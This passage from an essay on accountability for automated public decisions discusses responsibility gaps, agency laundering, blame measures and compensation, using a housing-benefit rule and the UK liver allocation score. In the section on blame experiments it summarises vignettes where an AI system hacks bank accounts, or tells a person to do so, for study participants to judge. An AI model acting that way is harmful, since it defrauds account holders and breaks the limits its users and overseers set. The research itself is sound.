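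Kiener and Himmelreich would treat the housing authority differently. Kiener distinguishes people who bring about an outcome from people who would have done so if others had not. The authority's program ended the support, whereas the caseworkers would have ended it only if the program had not. So the authority can be answerable even though the family would have lost the support anyway. This seems the better result for a public body, because an agency should not be able to refuse an explanation just because somebody else would have made the same decision.

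It is less clear whether correct decisions meet the condition about duties. The lorry driver had a duty to avoid hitting people, and the accident happened despite his precautions. The engineers, however, were supposed to make the program end support after 28 days. Kiener thinks everyone involved in developing and using an AI system has a general duty to guard against the risks normally associated with it. Homelessness is arguably a normal risk of cutting off someone's rent support, in which case even the engineers owe the family some kind of answer. But if their only duty was to make the program follow the Act, they owe no answer for the eviction, though they would for a bug. An authority could then reduce the number of answerable people by giving everyone a narrow enough job.

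Some readers will feel that answers are not enough and that someone should be to blame. Kiener replies that a responsibility gap exists only when responsibility is both absent and needed. Once people reliably answer for what they did, he sees no need for blame unless their answers reveal a fault. He may well be right, but the family would still owe its rent arrears.

### Should governments welcome some gaps?

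Most writers treat responsibility gaps as something to avoid. Danaher thinks they are sometimes useful because many choices are tragic, meaning that a person has conflicting obligations and must sacrifice one of them. If a doctor can save only one of two patients, either choice leaves a moral remainder, which is something still owed or regretted even though the choice was justified. People can ignore the conflict, take responsibility for the choice, or delegate the choice to someone else.

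Delegating a tragic choice to other people often moves the burden to them. Danaher gives the example of moderators who look at traumatic posts for Facebook so that its users don't have to. He argues that delegating the choice to a machine reduces the burden because a machine feels no distress, but only if people do not insist on tracing responsibility back to whoever delegated it.

He restricts this to reliable systems that deal with the conflict between the obligations. He also considers the objection that people remain responsible for choosing to delegate, and replies that this choice can be blameless even if the result is bad, as when two farmers ask an arbitrator to divide a disputed field. Organisations might also call a choice tragic to escape responsibility for it. Danaher wants them to discuss openly whether the choice really is tragic before they delegate it, and suggests that social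 insurance could compensate people for unexpected harm.

Danaher's argument is hard to apply to the housing program. Parliament either weighed the patients' interests against the cost of supporting them when it wrote the rule or failed to do so, and the program does not weigh them itself. To verify a program, someone also has to write down exactly what it must do, which makes the trade-off harder to ignore. Danaher concedes that algorithms can have this effect, but suggests that designers could deliberately leave some systems vague about how they balance considerations. But an agency could hardly prove that a vague system had struck the right balance, or explain to the family how it had done so.

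The choice is also not obviously tragic. With support capped at 900 a month, two extra months for all 300 patients would cost at most 540,000. Danaher thinks decisions about scarce public money are often tragic choices. But if this one is tragic, so is much of what governments do, and they could excuse themselves from responsibility for much of it.

Automation spares caseworkers having to tell a family that its support has ended while the mother is in hospital. This is a real benefit, but having that conversation might have upset a caseworker enough to report the problem.

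Mainz and colleagues give another reason to welcome responsibility gaps, using a case called Decision-Procedure Designer. A government plans to give money to people of modest means and can have either officials or an AI system decide who is eligible. Both would make the same kinds of errors equally often, and some errors would deny people money they are owed. The AI system is so complex that the government cannot anticipate everything it will do. Mainz and colleagues assume that nobody would then be fully responsible for its individual decisions.

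They argue that being responsible for wrongdoing is bad for the wrongdoer, even when it doesn't lead to punishment or a guilty conscience. If your daughter Anna were in hospital after a fight with Dora, and nobody could ever find out which of them attacked and which acted in self-defence, you would still hope that Anna was not the attacker. If that hope makes sense, the government has some reason to choose the AI system, because its errors would not make any official responsible for a wrong. They do not claim that this reason outweighs the case for keeping people responsible.

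One objection is that automation also prevents officials from being responsible for good decisions. The paper answers with invented values, in which each right decision is worth +10 to the person who makes it and each wrong one −10. If officials are right four times in ten, the average is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2 per decision. The AI system scores higher, at 0, because nobody is responsible for its decisions. With these values, the result reverses once officials are right more than half the time. The paper also suggests that wrong decisions may count for more than right ones, which would favor the AI system.

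None of this helps if there are no errors. Officials who are always right score +10 per decision, no matter how heavily errors are weighted, and the AI system still scores 0. The argument also assumes that the government cannot anticipate what the system will do, which is false for a verified program that applies a simple rule. For such a program, the argument as presented gives no reason to welcome a responsibility gap.

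Perhaps a defender of automation could argue that it spares officials from doing wrong even when they would make no error. If Aristotle is right that correctly applying a good law can be unjust, then an official who correctly ends the family's support takes part in an injustice. But if the Act leaves her no choice, she usually has a good excuse, so automation spares her little responsibility. If the rule is so cruel that she ought to refuse to apply it, the excuse fails and automation does protect her from doing wrong, but it also leaves the family without an official who might have refused.

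## Dividing responsibility among lawmakers, designers, agencies and officials

Several people had a part in applying the housing Act to the evicted family. Somebody turned the rule into a specification, a programmer wrote the code, a verifier proved it correct, the housing authority put it into use, and a caseworker took the family's phone call. Each of them contributed to what happened and can blame someone else. How responsible each one is depends on what they controlled and what they could have known.

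### Control and knowledge along the chain

Parliament controlled the most, because it wrote the rule. Rule-makers also influence how much freedom everyone below them has. *Designing for Responsibility* (Sattlegger, Van Den Hoven and Bharosa, 2022) examines the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. From 2013 to 2019, the tax authorities used a self-learning model to pick out applications that might be fraudulent, and families had to repay tens of thousands of euros over errors as small as a missing signature. Ministers wanted the benefits office to run like a machine. The cabinet cut the office's budget, and another ministry pressed it to pay for enforcement out of repayments and fines. Because the model treated foreign nationality as a sign of fraud, this was not a case of harmful but correct decisions. But the scandal shows how little freedom a government can leave to the people who carry out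 its policy.

The specification writer decides whatever the Act leaves open, such as whether a night at home interrupts an absence. The writer is also likely to notice problems, because writing precise conditions requires thinking about why people might be away. If the Act is clear, the writer cannot add an exception for patients but can tell the ministry that one is missing. In the Universal Credit case, apparently nobody warned the minister about double paydays.

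Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis argued in 2002 that automation gives system designers much of the discretion that front-line officials used to have. They drew on the Dutch agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines. In a "street-level bureaucracy", officials meet people and judge their cases. In a "screen-level bureaucracy", officials still handle cases, but a computer guides them through the decision. In a "system-level bureaucracy", the computer decides routine cases, and the people who design the system and translate the law into code make the important choices. A designer who takes a strict view of nights at home affects every family in the country without meeting any of them, while a caseworker who does so affects only the families on her own list.

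Governments and parliaments can also remove discretion before it reaches designers. A former director of the Dutch benefits office said there was "hardly any room for maneuver" in running the system, and Sattlegger and colleagues conclude that the government deliberately removed discretion at every level. The 28-day rule is similar because parliament made nearly all the choices itself.

The programmer controls whether the code does what the specification requires. If it does, the programmer is usually the least responsible and may know nothing about how long people stay in hospital, though what the programmer of a trading system knew sometimes matters in contract law. The verifier decides what to prove and knows better than anyone that the proof does not show that the rule is fair. If the authority advertises the program as "proven fair" and the verifier says nothing, the verifier helps to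 mislead the public, even if this silence did little to cause the eviction.

The housing authority cannot change the Act, but it decides what to monitor and what its staff can see. After the launch, it can also learn what parliament had to guess, such as who has lost support and why. Sattlegger and colleagues use the term "meta-task responsibility" for a duty to make sure other people can do their jobs without causing harm. They think the Dutch developers and managers failed in this duty. Staff had to check every application with a risk score above 0.8, plus between 30 and 100 of the next highest each month. They saw only the score, not the reasons for it, so they had little basis for disagreeing with the model.

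The caseworker knows the most about the family but has the least control, while parliament sets the rule without knowing anything about them. Everyone in between is responsible in large part for passing on what they learn to someone who can act on it. If a manager ignores ten reports about evictions of patients' families, the manager is much more to blame for the eleventh than the caseworker is. If the manager forwards the reports and parliament does nothing, parliament is to blame.

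### Could the system itself be responsible?

The program ended the support, so perhaps it is responsible too. In *Group agency and artificial intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List compares AI systems with organisations such as companies, which also pursue goals and affect the world without being human. Many people accept that a company can be responsible for what it does, and List tentatively argues that an AI system could be too, under certain conditions. He thinks regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can function as moral agents, or if there is an arrangement to transfer liability, or both.

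*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that building moral AI is too hard to be a requirement and that there are other ways to check a system's quality. It adds that transferring liability to a group can plausibly fill a responsibility gap only if there is already an independent reason to hold that group responsible. In *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) reject companies as a model for AI because they think the two differ too much. One difference is that a company consists of people who can explain its decisions and change its policies. A company also usually has money to pay compensation.

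Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that systems based on optimisation cannot respond to norms. The argument is mainly about language models whose training turns human ratings into a single score and adjusts the model to raise it. According to Sarma, an agent must treat some limits as absolute instead of weighing them against other goals, and it must be able to stop when it is about to cross one, even if continuing would score higher. Sarma argues that a system that maximises a single score can do neither. For example, if accuracy is worth 100 points, the system will give it up for 101 points of user satisfaction. Sarma does not think filters or hard-coded rules solve the problem, because people use them to manage the system from outside.

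The argument is probably too broad. Under Drechsler and Plump's strict order of priorities, a lower value can never justify an avoidable violation of a higher one. Sarma replies that any such ordering has a threshold at which the higher value can be traded for lower ones, but this is true only if the designers decide that some level of the higher value is good enough. It is also unclear whether a model that learned from a score still maximises that score when it answers a question.

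Sarma's main argument does not cover the housing program, because the program does not optimise anything. The program still fails Sarma's two conditions. It can stop, as a Catala program does when two exceptions conflict, but only in situations its designers defined in advance. It cannot recognise that ending a patient's support defeats the purpose of the rule, and it is far from the kind of moral agent List has in mind. Whatever is true of more capable systems, responsibility for the eviction stays with people. Blaming the program would also do little to help the family, since it has no money to compensate them and cannot amend the Act.

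### Many hands

When many people contribute to a harm, each can assume that somebody else is responsible. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) lists this "problem of many hands" among four barriers to accountability that Helen Nissenbaum described in 1996. The others are blaming bugs, finding a scapegoat, and claiming the benefits of a system while denying liability for its harms. A proof of correctness makes it harder to blame a bug but does not remove the other barriers. It may even make the problem of many hands slightly worse, because the verifier is one more person who can say that they did their job properly. Kiener worried that too many people are answerable, but the family still gets no answer if each of those people waits for the others to respond.

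Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, suggest a way to single somebody out. They define a person as responsible for a bad outcome if he or she could have prevented it whatever the others did. Suppose that 15 kg of a pollutant is enough to kill the fish in a river, and that factory A dumps 20 kg, then factory B dumps another 20 kg. Nobody is responsible by this definition. A could not have guaranteed that the fish would live, because B might have dumped its pollutant anyway, and B could not have saved them, because A had already dumped enough to kill them.

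But if A had held back, B could have saved the fish and would have been responsible for killing them. So A is responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible, which Jiang and Naumov call second-order responsibility. They give the example of a conference paper that nobody reviews. If the committee's chair never assigned the paper to anyone, the chair is responsible for the fact that no reviewer is responsible. Similarly, if nobody at the housing authority had the job of asking what the rule would do to patients, whoever divided up the work is responsible for that.

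Jiang and Naumov prove that when people each make one decision in turn, someone is always responsible for a bad outcome at some level. There can be more than two levels, but never more levels than people. Their definition of responsibility leaves out what people knew and what duties they had, so it can identify who should explain how the authority divided the work, but it cannot show that this person deserves blame.

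### Hiding behind the system

People with real power sometimes use a chain like this to avoid explaining themselves. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, give the example of a university department chair who wants to abolish a subject. The chair has the power to do so alone but does not want to face the angry specialists. The chair therefore appoints a committee of people who are certain to abolish it, and tells the specialists that it was the committee's decision. Rubel and colleagues call this agency laundering. A person or organisation launders its agency if it:

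1. is morally responsible for some area of activity,
2. makes sure that another person, process or technology helps to cause what happens there,
3. suggests that this helper has morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability,
4. thereby obscures its own part in causing what happens, and
5. as a result, does not properly account for events for which it is responsible.

The last condition distinguishes laundering responsibility from delegating it honestly. A chair who sets up a committee out of a real commitment to democratic decisions is delegating honestly, even if the result is easy to predict. The chair has to account only for setting up the committee.

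Rubel and colleagues also discuss the school district in Houston, Texas, which used the EVAAS program to help decide which teachers to dismiss. The program analyses pupils' test scores. The district defended it as a reliable measure of pupils' progress, but that progress is not the same as a teacher's contribution to it, so the teachers who lost their jobs never got a proper explanation.

A proof of correctness is especially useful for laundering agency because it is impressive and true. Suppose the family asks why patients lose their support, and the minister answers that mathematicians have verified the program. The minister has praised the program's reliability and avoided the question. The authority would not be laundering its agency if it said that the program applies a rule parliament chose and told the family which minister can explain that choice.

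In the Universal Credit case, the government argued that its computer would be difficult to change. This defence is harder to classify. The department had commissioned the computer itself, but it had to defend the argument in court, so it still had to give an account.

Responsibility can also fall on someone who had very little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes this pattern in several well-known accidents involving automated systems and in the news coverage of them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to EPIC, a community of ethnographers, a moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

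Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where people blame someone who had limited control over an automated system. An agency can create one even when a benefits decision is correct and there is no crash to investigate, by making a caseworker sign every decision without giving her the power to change any of them. When the support ends, the family sees her name on the letter. She may owe them an honest explanation, but treating her as the person who decided would blame her for a decision she could not change.

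### Measuring each person's contribution

Some computer scientists have tried to measure how much each person contributed to an outcome. In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on that person. Someone who did not help cause the outcome has a degree of 0.

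Suppose a five-member board at the housing authority approves the program by majority vote. If all five vote in favour, two members would have to switch sides, making the vote 3–2, before a third could stop the launch by switching. So k is 2, and each member's degree of responsibility is 1/(2 + 1) = 1/3. If the actual vote is 3–2, any of the three members in favour could have stopped the launch by switching, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1.

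| Vote | k | Degree for each member in favour | Sum of the degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 2 | 1/3 | 5/3 |
| 4–1 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 3–2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The degrees of responsibility do not add up to 1, so they are not shares of a whole. They also become very small in large groups. In Halpern's later paper *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), each voter has a degree of only 1/501 after a vote of 1,001–0. That may be a reasonable measure of causal influence, but a careless board member is no less blameworthy because the authority has appointed hundreds of other careless members.

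The measure also does not depend on who did something wrong. The family would have kept its home if the mother had not gone into hospital, so her degree of responsibility for the eviction is 1, the same as parliament's. The authority's degree could be lower. Without the program, caseworkers might have ended the support anyway, so the outcome would depend on the program only if they also failed to act. If the model counts that failure as one additional change, the authority's degree is 1/2. That does not make the mother twice as much to blame as the authority.

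Chockler and Halpern measure blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person could expect to have, given their beliefs. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) illustrates this with a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet. None of them knows who has it. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

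This is an improvement, but it can assign less blame to people who fail to consider the risks. Suppose a board member expects a 3–2 vote and believes there is a 10% chance that the program will make a patient's family homeless. If she votes in favour, her degree of blame is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. A colleague who also votes in favour but never considered patients gets 0. The authority could base the calculation on what the colleague should have known, but deciding what that was is the hard part.

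*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proposes a system that records every command in a team of robots and AI agents and uses the records to analyse accidents. It calculates each party's degree of responsibility separately from culpability, and counts a party as culpable only if it broke a recorded duty and the breach affected the outcome. In the housing case, such a system would rightly clear the programmer and the caseworker if they had done their jobs. But it would also clear parliament, unless somebody had recorded a duty to find out how the rule would affect patients.

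### A theorem about accountability

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that in some groups of people and AI agents, nobody can divide responsibility properly. Their Accountability Incompleteness Theorem starts from four axioms:

- **Attributability:** a party can bear responsibility only if it had a causal effect on the outcome.
- **Foreseeability Bound:** a party's share cannot exceed the probability it could have given to the outcome when it acted.
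- **Non-Vacuity:** at least one party's share must reach some minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares must add up to 100%.

The theorem concerns feedback loops in which people and AI agents react to each other. An AI agent's autonomy is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1, one for how far it acts outside what its supervisor would approve and one for how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. According to the theorem, no division of responsibility can satisfy all four axioms if Λ, the lowest autonomy of any AI agent in such loops, is greater than 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of members in the smallest loop.

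In the main step of their proof, Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that for some outcomes, only members of the loop can be responsible, and none of them can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ. Their shares of responsibility can then add up to at most n × (1 − Λ), where n is the number of members. In one example, people and trading agents form a loop of three, so the threshold for Λ is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. If Λ is 0.7, the shares add up to at most 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, and at least 10% of the responsibility belongs to nobody.

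The limit on foresight looks doubtful. If a group of AI agents rejects 99% of applicants, any official can foresee a rejection with near certainty, however independent the agents are. Tibebu and Shemtaga also tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated systems, but they say this confirms only that the model is consistent, not that it describes real systems.

Even if the theorem is correct, the authority cannot use it as an excuse, because it does not apply to a fixed-rule system like the housing program. The program does only what the authority approved in advance, so its autonomy is about 0, while the threshold is at least 0.5 even for the smallest possible loop. The program also does not adapt to how caseworkers respond, so there is no feedback loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that systems without such loops remain governable however autonomous they are.

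The new-disease version of the housing case seems to contradict their further claim that, below the threshold, some division of responsibility always satisfies the axioms. Suppose that parliament, the specification writer and the authority could each have foreseen only a 5% chance of the evictions. Under the Foreseeability Bound, their shares add up to at most 15%, but Completeness requires 100%. The proof excludes such cases by assuming that the probabilities add up to at least 1. So even an ordinary rule, with no AI involved, can make the axioms impossible to satisfy together. Completeness is probably the mistaken axiom, since some harms may be nobody's fault.

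### Whom people blame in experiments

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four psychology experiments on how people divide responsibility between humans and AI. In the scenarios, a bank employee and a partner process loans and make a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but it is unclear which of them caused it. Participants rated the employee's responsibility from 0 to 100. In some versions they imagined being the employee, and in others they judged someone else. The effect size d is the difference between two average ratings, measured in standard deviations.

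| Experiment | Participants | Partner is an AI | Partner is human | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: judging oneself | 302 | 47.8 | 40.8 | 0.24 |
| 2: judging someone else, serious harm | 602 in both versions | 65.6 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
| 2: judging someone else, minor harm | | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |
| 3: judging oneself | 296 | 58.9 | 48.5 | 0.52 |
| 4: judging someone else | 601 in both versions | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |
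| 4: judging oneself | | 55.6 | 45.3 | 0.46 |

People held the employee more responsible when the partner was an AI, even when they were judging themselves. The second experiment suggests this is because they saw the AI as less autonomous. The researchers did not register their plans in advance, but the result is fairly consistent across the four experiments. It also fits Elish's concern, since nothing in the stories suggested the employee was at fault.

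Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, found that the answer depends on who made the choices. In their stories, an AI system hacks bank accounts after a user asks it for money. One experiment recruited 159 people, although the reported group sizes add up to 162, and varied how much the AI decided for itself. Participants rated blame from 0 to 100:

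| Who chose what | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the method | 86.7 | 47.4 | 0.96 |
| The user chose the goal, the AI the method | 49.7 | 73.7 | 0.48 |
| The AI chose both | 49.4 | 73.2 | 0.44 |

Another experiment, with 160 participants, reversed the roles. When the AI told a person to hack the accounts and the person did it, participants still blamed the person more than the AI (86.5 to 57.2, effect size 0.73).

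The housing program is most like the AI that received both its goal and its method, so people might blame whoever gave the instructions instead of the program. But the user in that story wanted to rob a bank, while parliament only wanted to stop paying for empty flats. Neither group of researchers tested a lawful decision that correctly followed a rule.

Carro and Lagnado also found that people can blame a user less when the AI is described as two components, a language model that makes the plan and a tool that carries it out. In a further experiment with 160 participants, this description reduced the average blame for the user from 49.7 to 28.2 when the AI had chosen the method, although the user had done the same thing. If people react to government systems in the same way, an agency could attract less blame for a decision just by describing its software as several components.

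## Owing repair without being at fault

Suppose that nobody was at fault for the eviction. Parliament could not have foreseen the new disease, the engineers matched the program to the Act, and the caseworker rang the landlord and warned her manager. The family has still lost its home, and the government may owe it something. The law already requires compensation without fault in some cases, such as when a crew damages a dock to save its ship or a state takes a farmer's field for a railway. It is less clear whether this duty extends to the loss of a benefit that the claimant had no legal right to.

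### What is left over after a justified choice

Bernard Williams used the example of a careful lorry driver who runs over a child to explain what he called agent-regret. The driver regrets that he killed the child, not just that the child died, as a bystander might. He will probably want to do something for the parents, even if nothing he does can be enough. His friends will tell him it was not his fault, and they are right, but Williams thought people would have doubts about a driver who accepted this too easily. A housing authority cannot feel regret, but it can do what regret leads people to do, such as admitting its part in what happened and offering help.

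Unlike the driver, who did not choose to hurt anyone, a doctor who can save only one of two patients has to choose. Lisa Tessman, whose work Danaher summarises, distinguishes such dilemmas from ordinary moral conflicts. In an ordinary conflict, the more important duty may cancel the other, as when you miss a lunch appointment to take an injured stranger to hospital. In a dilemma, neither duty cancels the other, and the moral remainder comes from the duty the doctor leaves unmet whatever she does.

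Some philosophers deny that there are any dilemmas, because nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. Their argument concerns five statements:

1. The doctor ought to save the first patient.
2. She ought to save the second patient.
3. If she ought to do each of these things, she ought to do both.
4. She ought to do something only if she can do it.
5. She cannot do both.

These statements cannot all be true. The objectors keep the last three and conclude that one of the first two is false. Williams instead rejected the third in a 1965 paper. The doctor can save either patient, so each duty passes the fourth statement's test, and only the combined duty fails it. Tessman rejects the fourth for some especially serious requirements, which she calls non-negotiable. Williams's reply seems to give up less, since it keeps the sensible idea that duties have to be possible.

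Another objection is that people can work out which duty is stronger. If one patient is 80 and the other 50, the doctor could estimate how many healthy years each would gain and save the one who would gain more. Danaher replies that such a calculation does not make people's choices feel settled. Someone who gives to a deworming charity because it does more good per dollar will still think about the homeless people whom a local charity could have helped. The feeling proves little by itself, because people also feel guilty about things they were right to do. But a smaller duty can remain even if the calculation is correct. The doctor should at least be willing to explain her choice to the other patient's family.

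Parliament faced no dilemma over hospital patients once it knew about them, because it could have exempted them and still stopped paying for empty flats. The caseworker was closer to a dilemma, because she had a duty to follow the Act and perhaps also a duty not to help make a family homeless.

### One liver and two patients

Britain allocates some donated livers by a calculation much like the doctor's. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the system began on 20 March 2018 and covers livers from donors who died through loss of brain function, mainly for adults. Allen, Taylor and colleagues report in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that livers previously went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose a patient by need. The new scheme uses one statistical model to predict how long a patient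 would survive on the waiting list and another to predict how long the patient would survive after a transplant. The Transplant Benefit Score is roughly the difference between the two predictions over five years, and for most patients a higher score means a higher place in the queue. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* explains that the score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor.

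The scheme had evidence behind it. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes a simulation in which allocation by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and produced the most years of life. But the score strongly favours older patients. The table gives median figures from modelling that combined records of patients at Edinburgh's transplant unit, from 2002 to 2023, with synthetic data:

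| | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (UK scale) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two groups are equally ill on the severity scale and do about equally well after a transplant. The older group scores nearly twice as high because the model predicts that they would die much sooner without one. Patients normally need a severity of at least 49 to join the waiting list. Some older patients could score high enough to probably get a liver even if their severity was below 49, whereas many younger patients needed a severity above 60.

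The five-year limit can change which patient gets the liver. Suppose a younger patient would live for two years without a transplant and 30 with one, while an older patient would live for one year without and 12 with. Over their whole lives, the younger patient gains 28 years and the older one 11. If the calculation stops after five years, the younger patient gains three and the older one four, so the older patient gets the liver.

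The score's defenders can point out that it achieved much of its purpose. Deaths on the waiting list fell in the short term, and death rates evened out across age groups. agediscrimination.info's *Algorithmic bias age discrimination contributing to liver transplant waiting times* notes that younger patients already waited longer before 2018, so the algorithm cannot fully explain the gap. However, the American and Eurotransplant systems do not favour older patients in this way. Even when the computer subtracts correctly, the predictions it uses may be inaccurate because they relied on data from a limited period and a biased sample of waiting patients.

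Somebody would go without a liver even if everyone accepted the score. It would be odd to pay every patient who was passed over, because nobody took anything from them and the liver went to someone who needed it. The service owes a younger patient an honest explanation, including the five-year limit, and a serious effort to find out whether the score is wrong. The service is sponsoring a three-year study of how people's social background affects their chances of joining the list and receiving a liver, according to the Health Research Authority's *Equity of access to liver transplantation in the UK*.

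### Paying for harm that was justified

In other cases money is clearly due. In a 1978 paper, the philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker caught in a mountain blizzard who breaks into an empty cabin and survives for three days by eating the owner's food and burning the furniture. Almost everyone thinks the hiker was justified in doing this but should still pay the owner.

One explanation is that the owner's right was outweighed but still existed, and that compensation takes the place of respecting it. Another is that the owner had no right to keep a freezing person out, but that it would be unfair to make him bear the whole cost of the rescue. On the first explanation, the evicted family is owed compensation only if the government overrode a right of theirs, whereas on the second it may be enough that they bore a cost that everyone should have shared.

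The Minnesota Supreme Court decided a case of this sort in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* in 1910. A steamship was unloading at a dock in Duluth when a storm made it too dangerous to leave. The crew kept the ship tied up and replaced the ropes as they wore out, while the waves threw it against the dock and did $500 of damage. The court accepted that the crew had acted sensibly but still made the shipowner pay, because the crew had deliberately saved the ship at the dock owner's expense. If the storm had driven a helpless ship into the dock, the shipowner would have owed nothing. A dissenting judge thought the dock's owner had accepted the risk by letting ships moor there.

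In the version with the new disease, the first evictions are more like the case of the helpless ship, because nobody in government knew what effect the rule was having. If the government keeps the rule for another six months after the reports come in, while it drafts an amendment, it may have good reasons, but it is knowingly letting the harm continue, like a crew that holds its ship against the dock.

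Having to pay also shows whether the harm was worth it. Suppose the 28-day rule saves 5 million a year. The government could spend the 540,000 needed to support the 300 patients and still save nearly 4.5 million. If the savings were too small to cover the payments, the rule would probably be a bad idea.

Governments already pay for lawful harm when they expropriate land. The US Constitution requires just compensation when the state takes private property for public use, and Germany's Basic Law allows expropriation only under a statute that also regulates compensation. A farmer whose field becomes a railway line gets paid even though the railway is useful, because otherwise the farmer would contribute far more to it than the neighbours do.

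The obvious objection is that the field, the dock and the cabin belonged to somebody, whereas the rent support belonged to the family only for as long as the Act gave it to them. The state therefore took nothing of theirs when it stopped paying. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on Feinberg's hiker example, at least on the first explanation.

French law can require the state to compensate people for harm even when the state is not at fault. A 1934 law banned certain cream substitutes, and a dairy company called La Fleurette had to stop making one. In 1938 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ordered the state to compensate the company, although the law was valid and the company had no right to keep selling a banned product. The court saw no sign that parliament had wanted one company to bear a burden that served the general interest. French courts use the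 principle sparingly. The loss has to be serious and fall on few people, and parliament can exclude compensation.

Some limits of this kind are necessary. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes observed in 1922 that government could hardly go on if it had to pay for every loss in property value its laws caused. Under the French test, the evicted family would have a fairly good case, because losing a home is serious and few claimants are in hospital for 40 days. A landlord who earns slightly less because parliament lowers the cap on rent support would have a weak case.

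### Taking responsibility or buying insurance

The family might not be satisfied if the money arrived without explanation. The philosopher David Enoch distinguishes being responsible for something from taking responsibility for it. Some events are outside a person's control but still close to them, such as what their child or country does. Enoch thinks that people are not automatically responsible for these events, but that morality can require them to take responsibility, somewhat as a person takes on a duty by making a promise. Someone who then refuses is to blame for refusing.

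Trystan Goetze's idea of moral entanglement helps to explain who owes repair. The duty comes from a role that is part of who a person is, as when a parent helps put right what a child has damaged. For people who build computer systems, that role is their profession. The argument seems even stronger for a public authority, which runs the program in the public's name and which the family has to deal with. It is less clear where entanglement stops, because the hospital and the landlord also have some connection with the eviction, and there is no agreed view of their roles as there is of a parent's.

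A sceptic could say that repair without fault is only insurance. If the family receives the same amount whether or not anybody did wrong, the point must be to spread the loss, and a fund for everyone who loses a home through illness would do that better. New Zealand has had a similar public scheme for accidents since 1974. It pays injured people regardless of fault, and in return they mostly cannot sue.

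The sceptic is largely right about the money. A fund would probably pay sooner than a court, and it would not treat a family that lost its home through the Act better than one that lost it through a flood. But even if a charity paid off the family's arrears and found them a flat, the government would still owe them an explanation and some effort to stop the same thing happening to others, which an insurer does not owe its customers. If a fund paid 300 families a year from a general budget, the ministry might never notice that its own rule was making them homeless, so it would be better to charge the payments to the ministry.

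### When the design is the defect

Product liability law has long made manufacturers pay without proof of carelessness. American lawyers distinguish two main kinds of defect in the product itself. A ladder that collapses because one rung is cracked has a manufacturing defect, since it departs from its design. If every ladder of that model collapses because the drawings specify rungs that are too thin, the ladders have a design defect, even though each one matches the drawings. Under the American Law Institute's influential 1998 summary of the law, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it.

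In software, the closest thing to a manufacturing defect is code that departs from its specification. A proof of correctness largely defeats a claim based on that kind of defect, but not a claim that the design itself is defective. It could even help the claimant show that the harm was no accident and that every household in the same position will suffer it. The five-year limit in the liver score and the 28-day rule are both matters of design. The reasonable alternative to the 28-day rule is to add an exception for hospital patients.

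### What the new European rules cover

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), uses one test for both kinds of defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Software now counts as a product. According to the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the directive, this includes AI systems and software that customers use over the internet. A manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour stays liable for the harm that behaviour causes, which would cover Matthias's learning lift if it injured someone.

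The Directive covers a company that sells benefits software to the housing authority, because the recitals treat products made for publicly funded services as commercial. It may not cover an authority that writes its own software. The definition of a manufacturer includes those who make products for their own use, but the Directive applies only to products supplied or first used in the course of a commercial activity, and paying out benefits is probably not one.

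The larger obstacle is that the Directive covers only certain kinds of harm, namely death and personal injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data not used for work. Under its recitals, pure economic loss and discrimination do not by themselves create liability. A reduced benefit is a purely economic loss, so Ms Johnson could not have used the Directive to recover her £120.96, even if the program had been defective. The evicted family's loss is also mostly economic. If the eviction caused a medically recognised psychological illness, the Directive could in principle cover that illness and the resulting economic losses, but the family would still have to prove that the program was defective.

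Even then, the manufacturer has several defences, which work out differently for a verified program:

| The manufacturer proves that | Effect in a case like the housing one |
|---|---|
| The defect is due to compliance with legal requirements | Protects a program that applies the Act exactly, but not a company that chose its own formula |
| Nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge available at the time | Unlikely to work if published hospital statistics would have revealed the problem, but may work for the new disease |
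| The defect probably arose after the product went on the market | Not available if the defect is in software that the manufacturer can still update |
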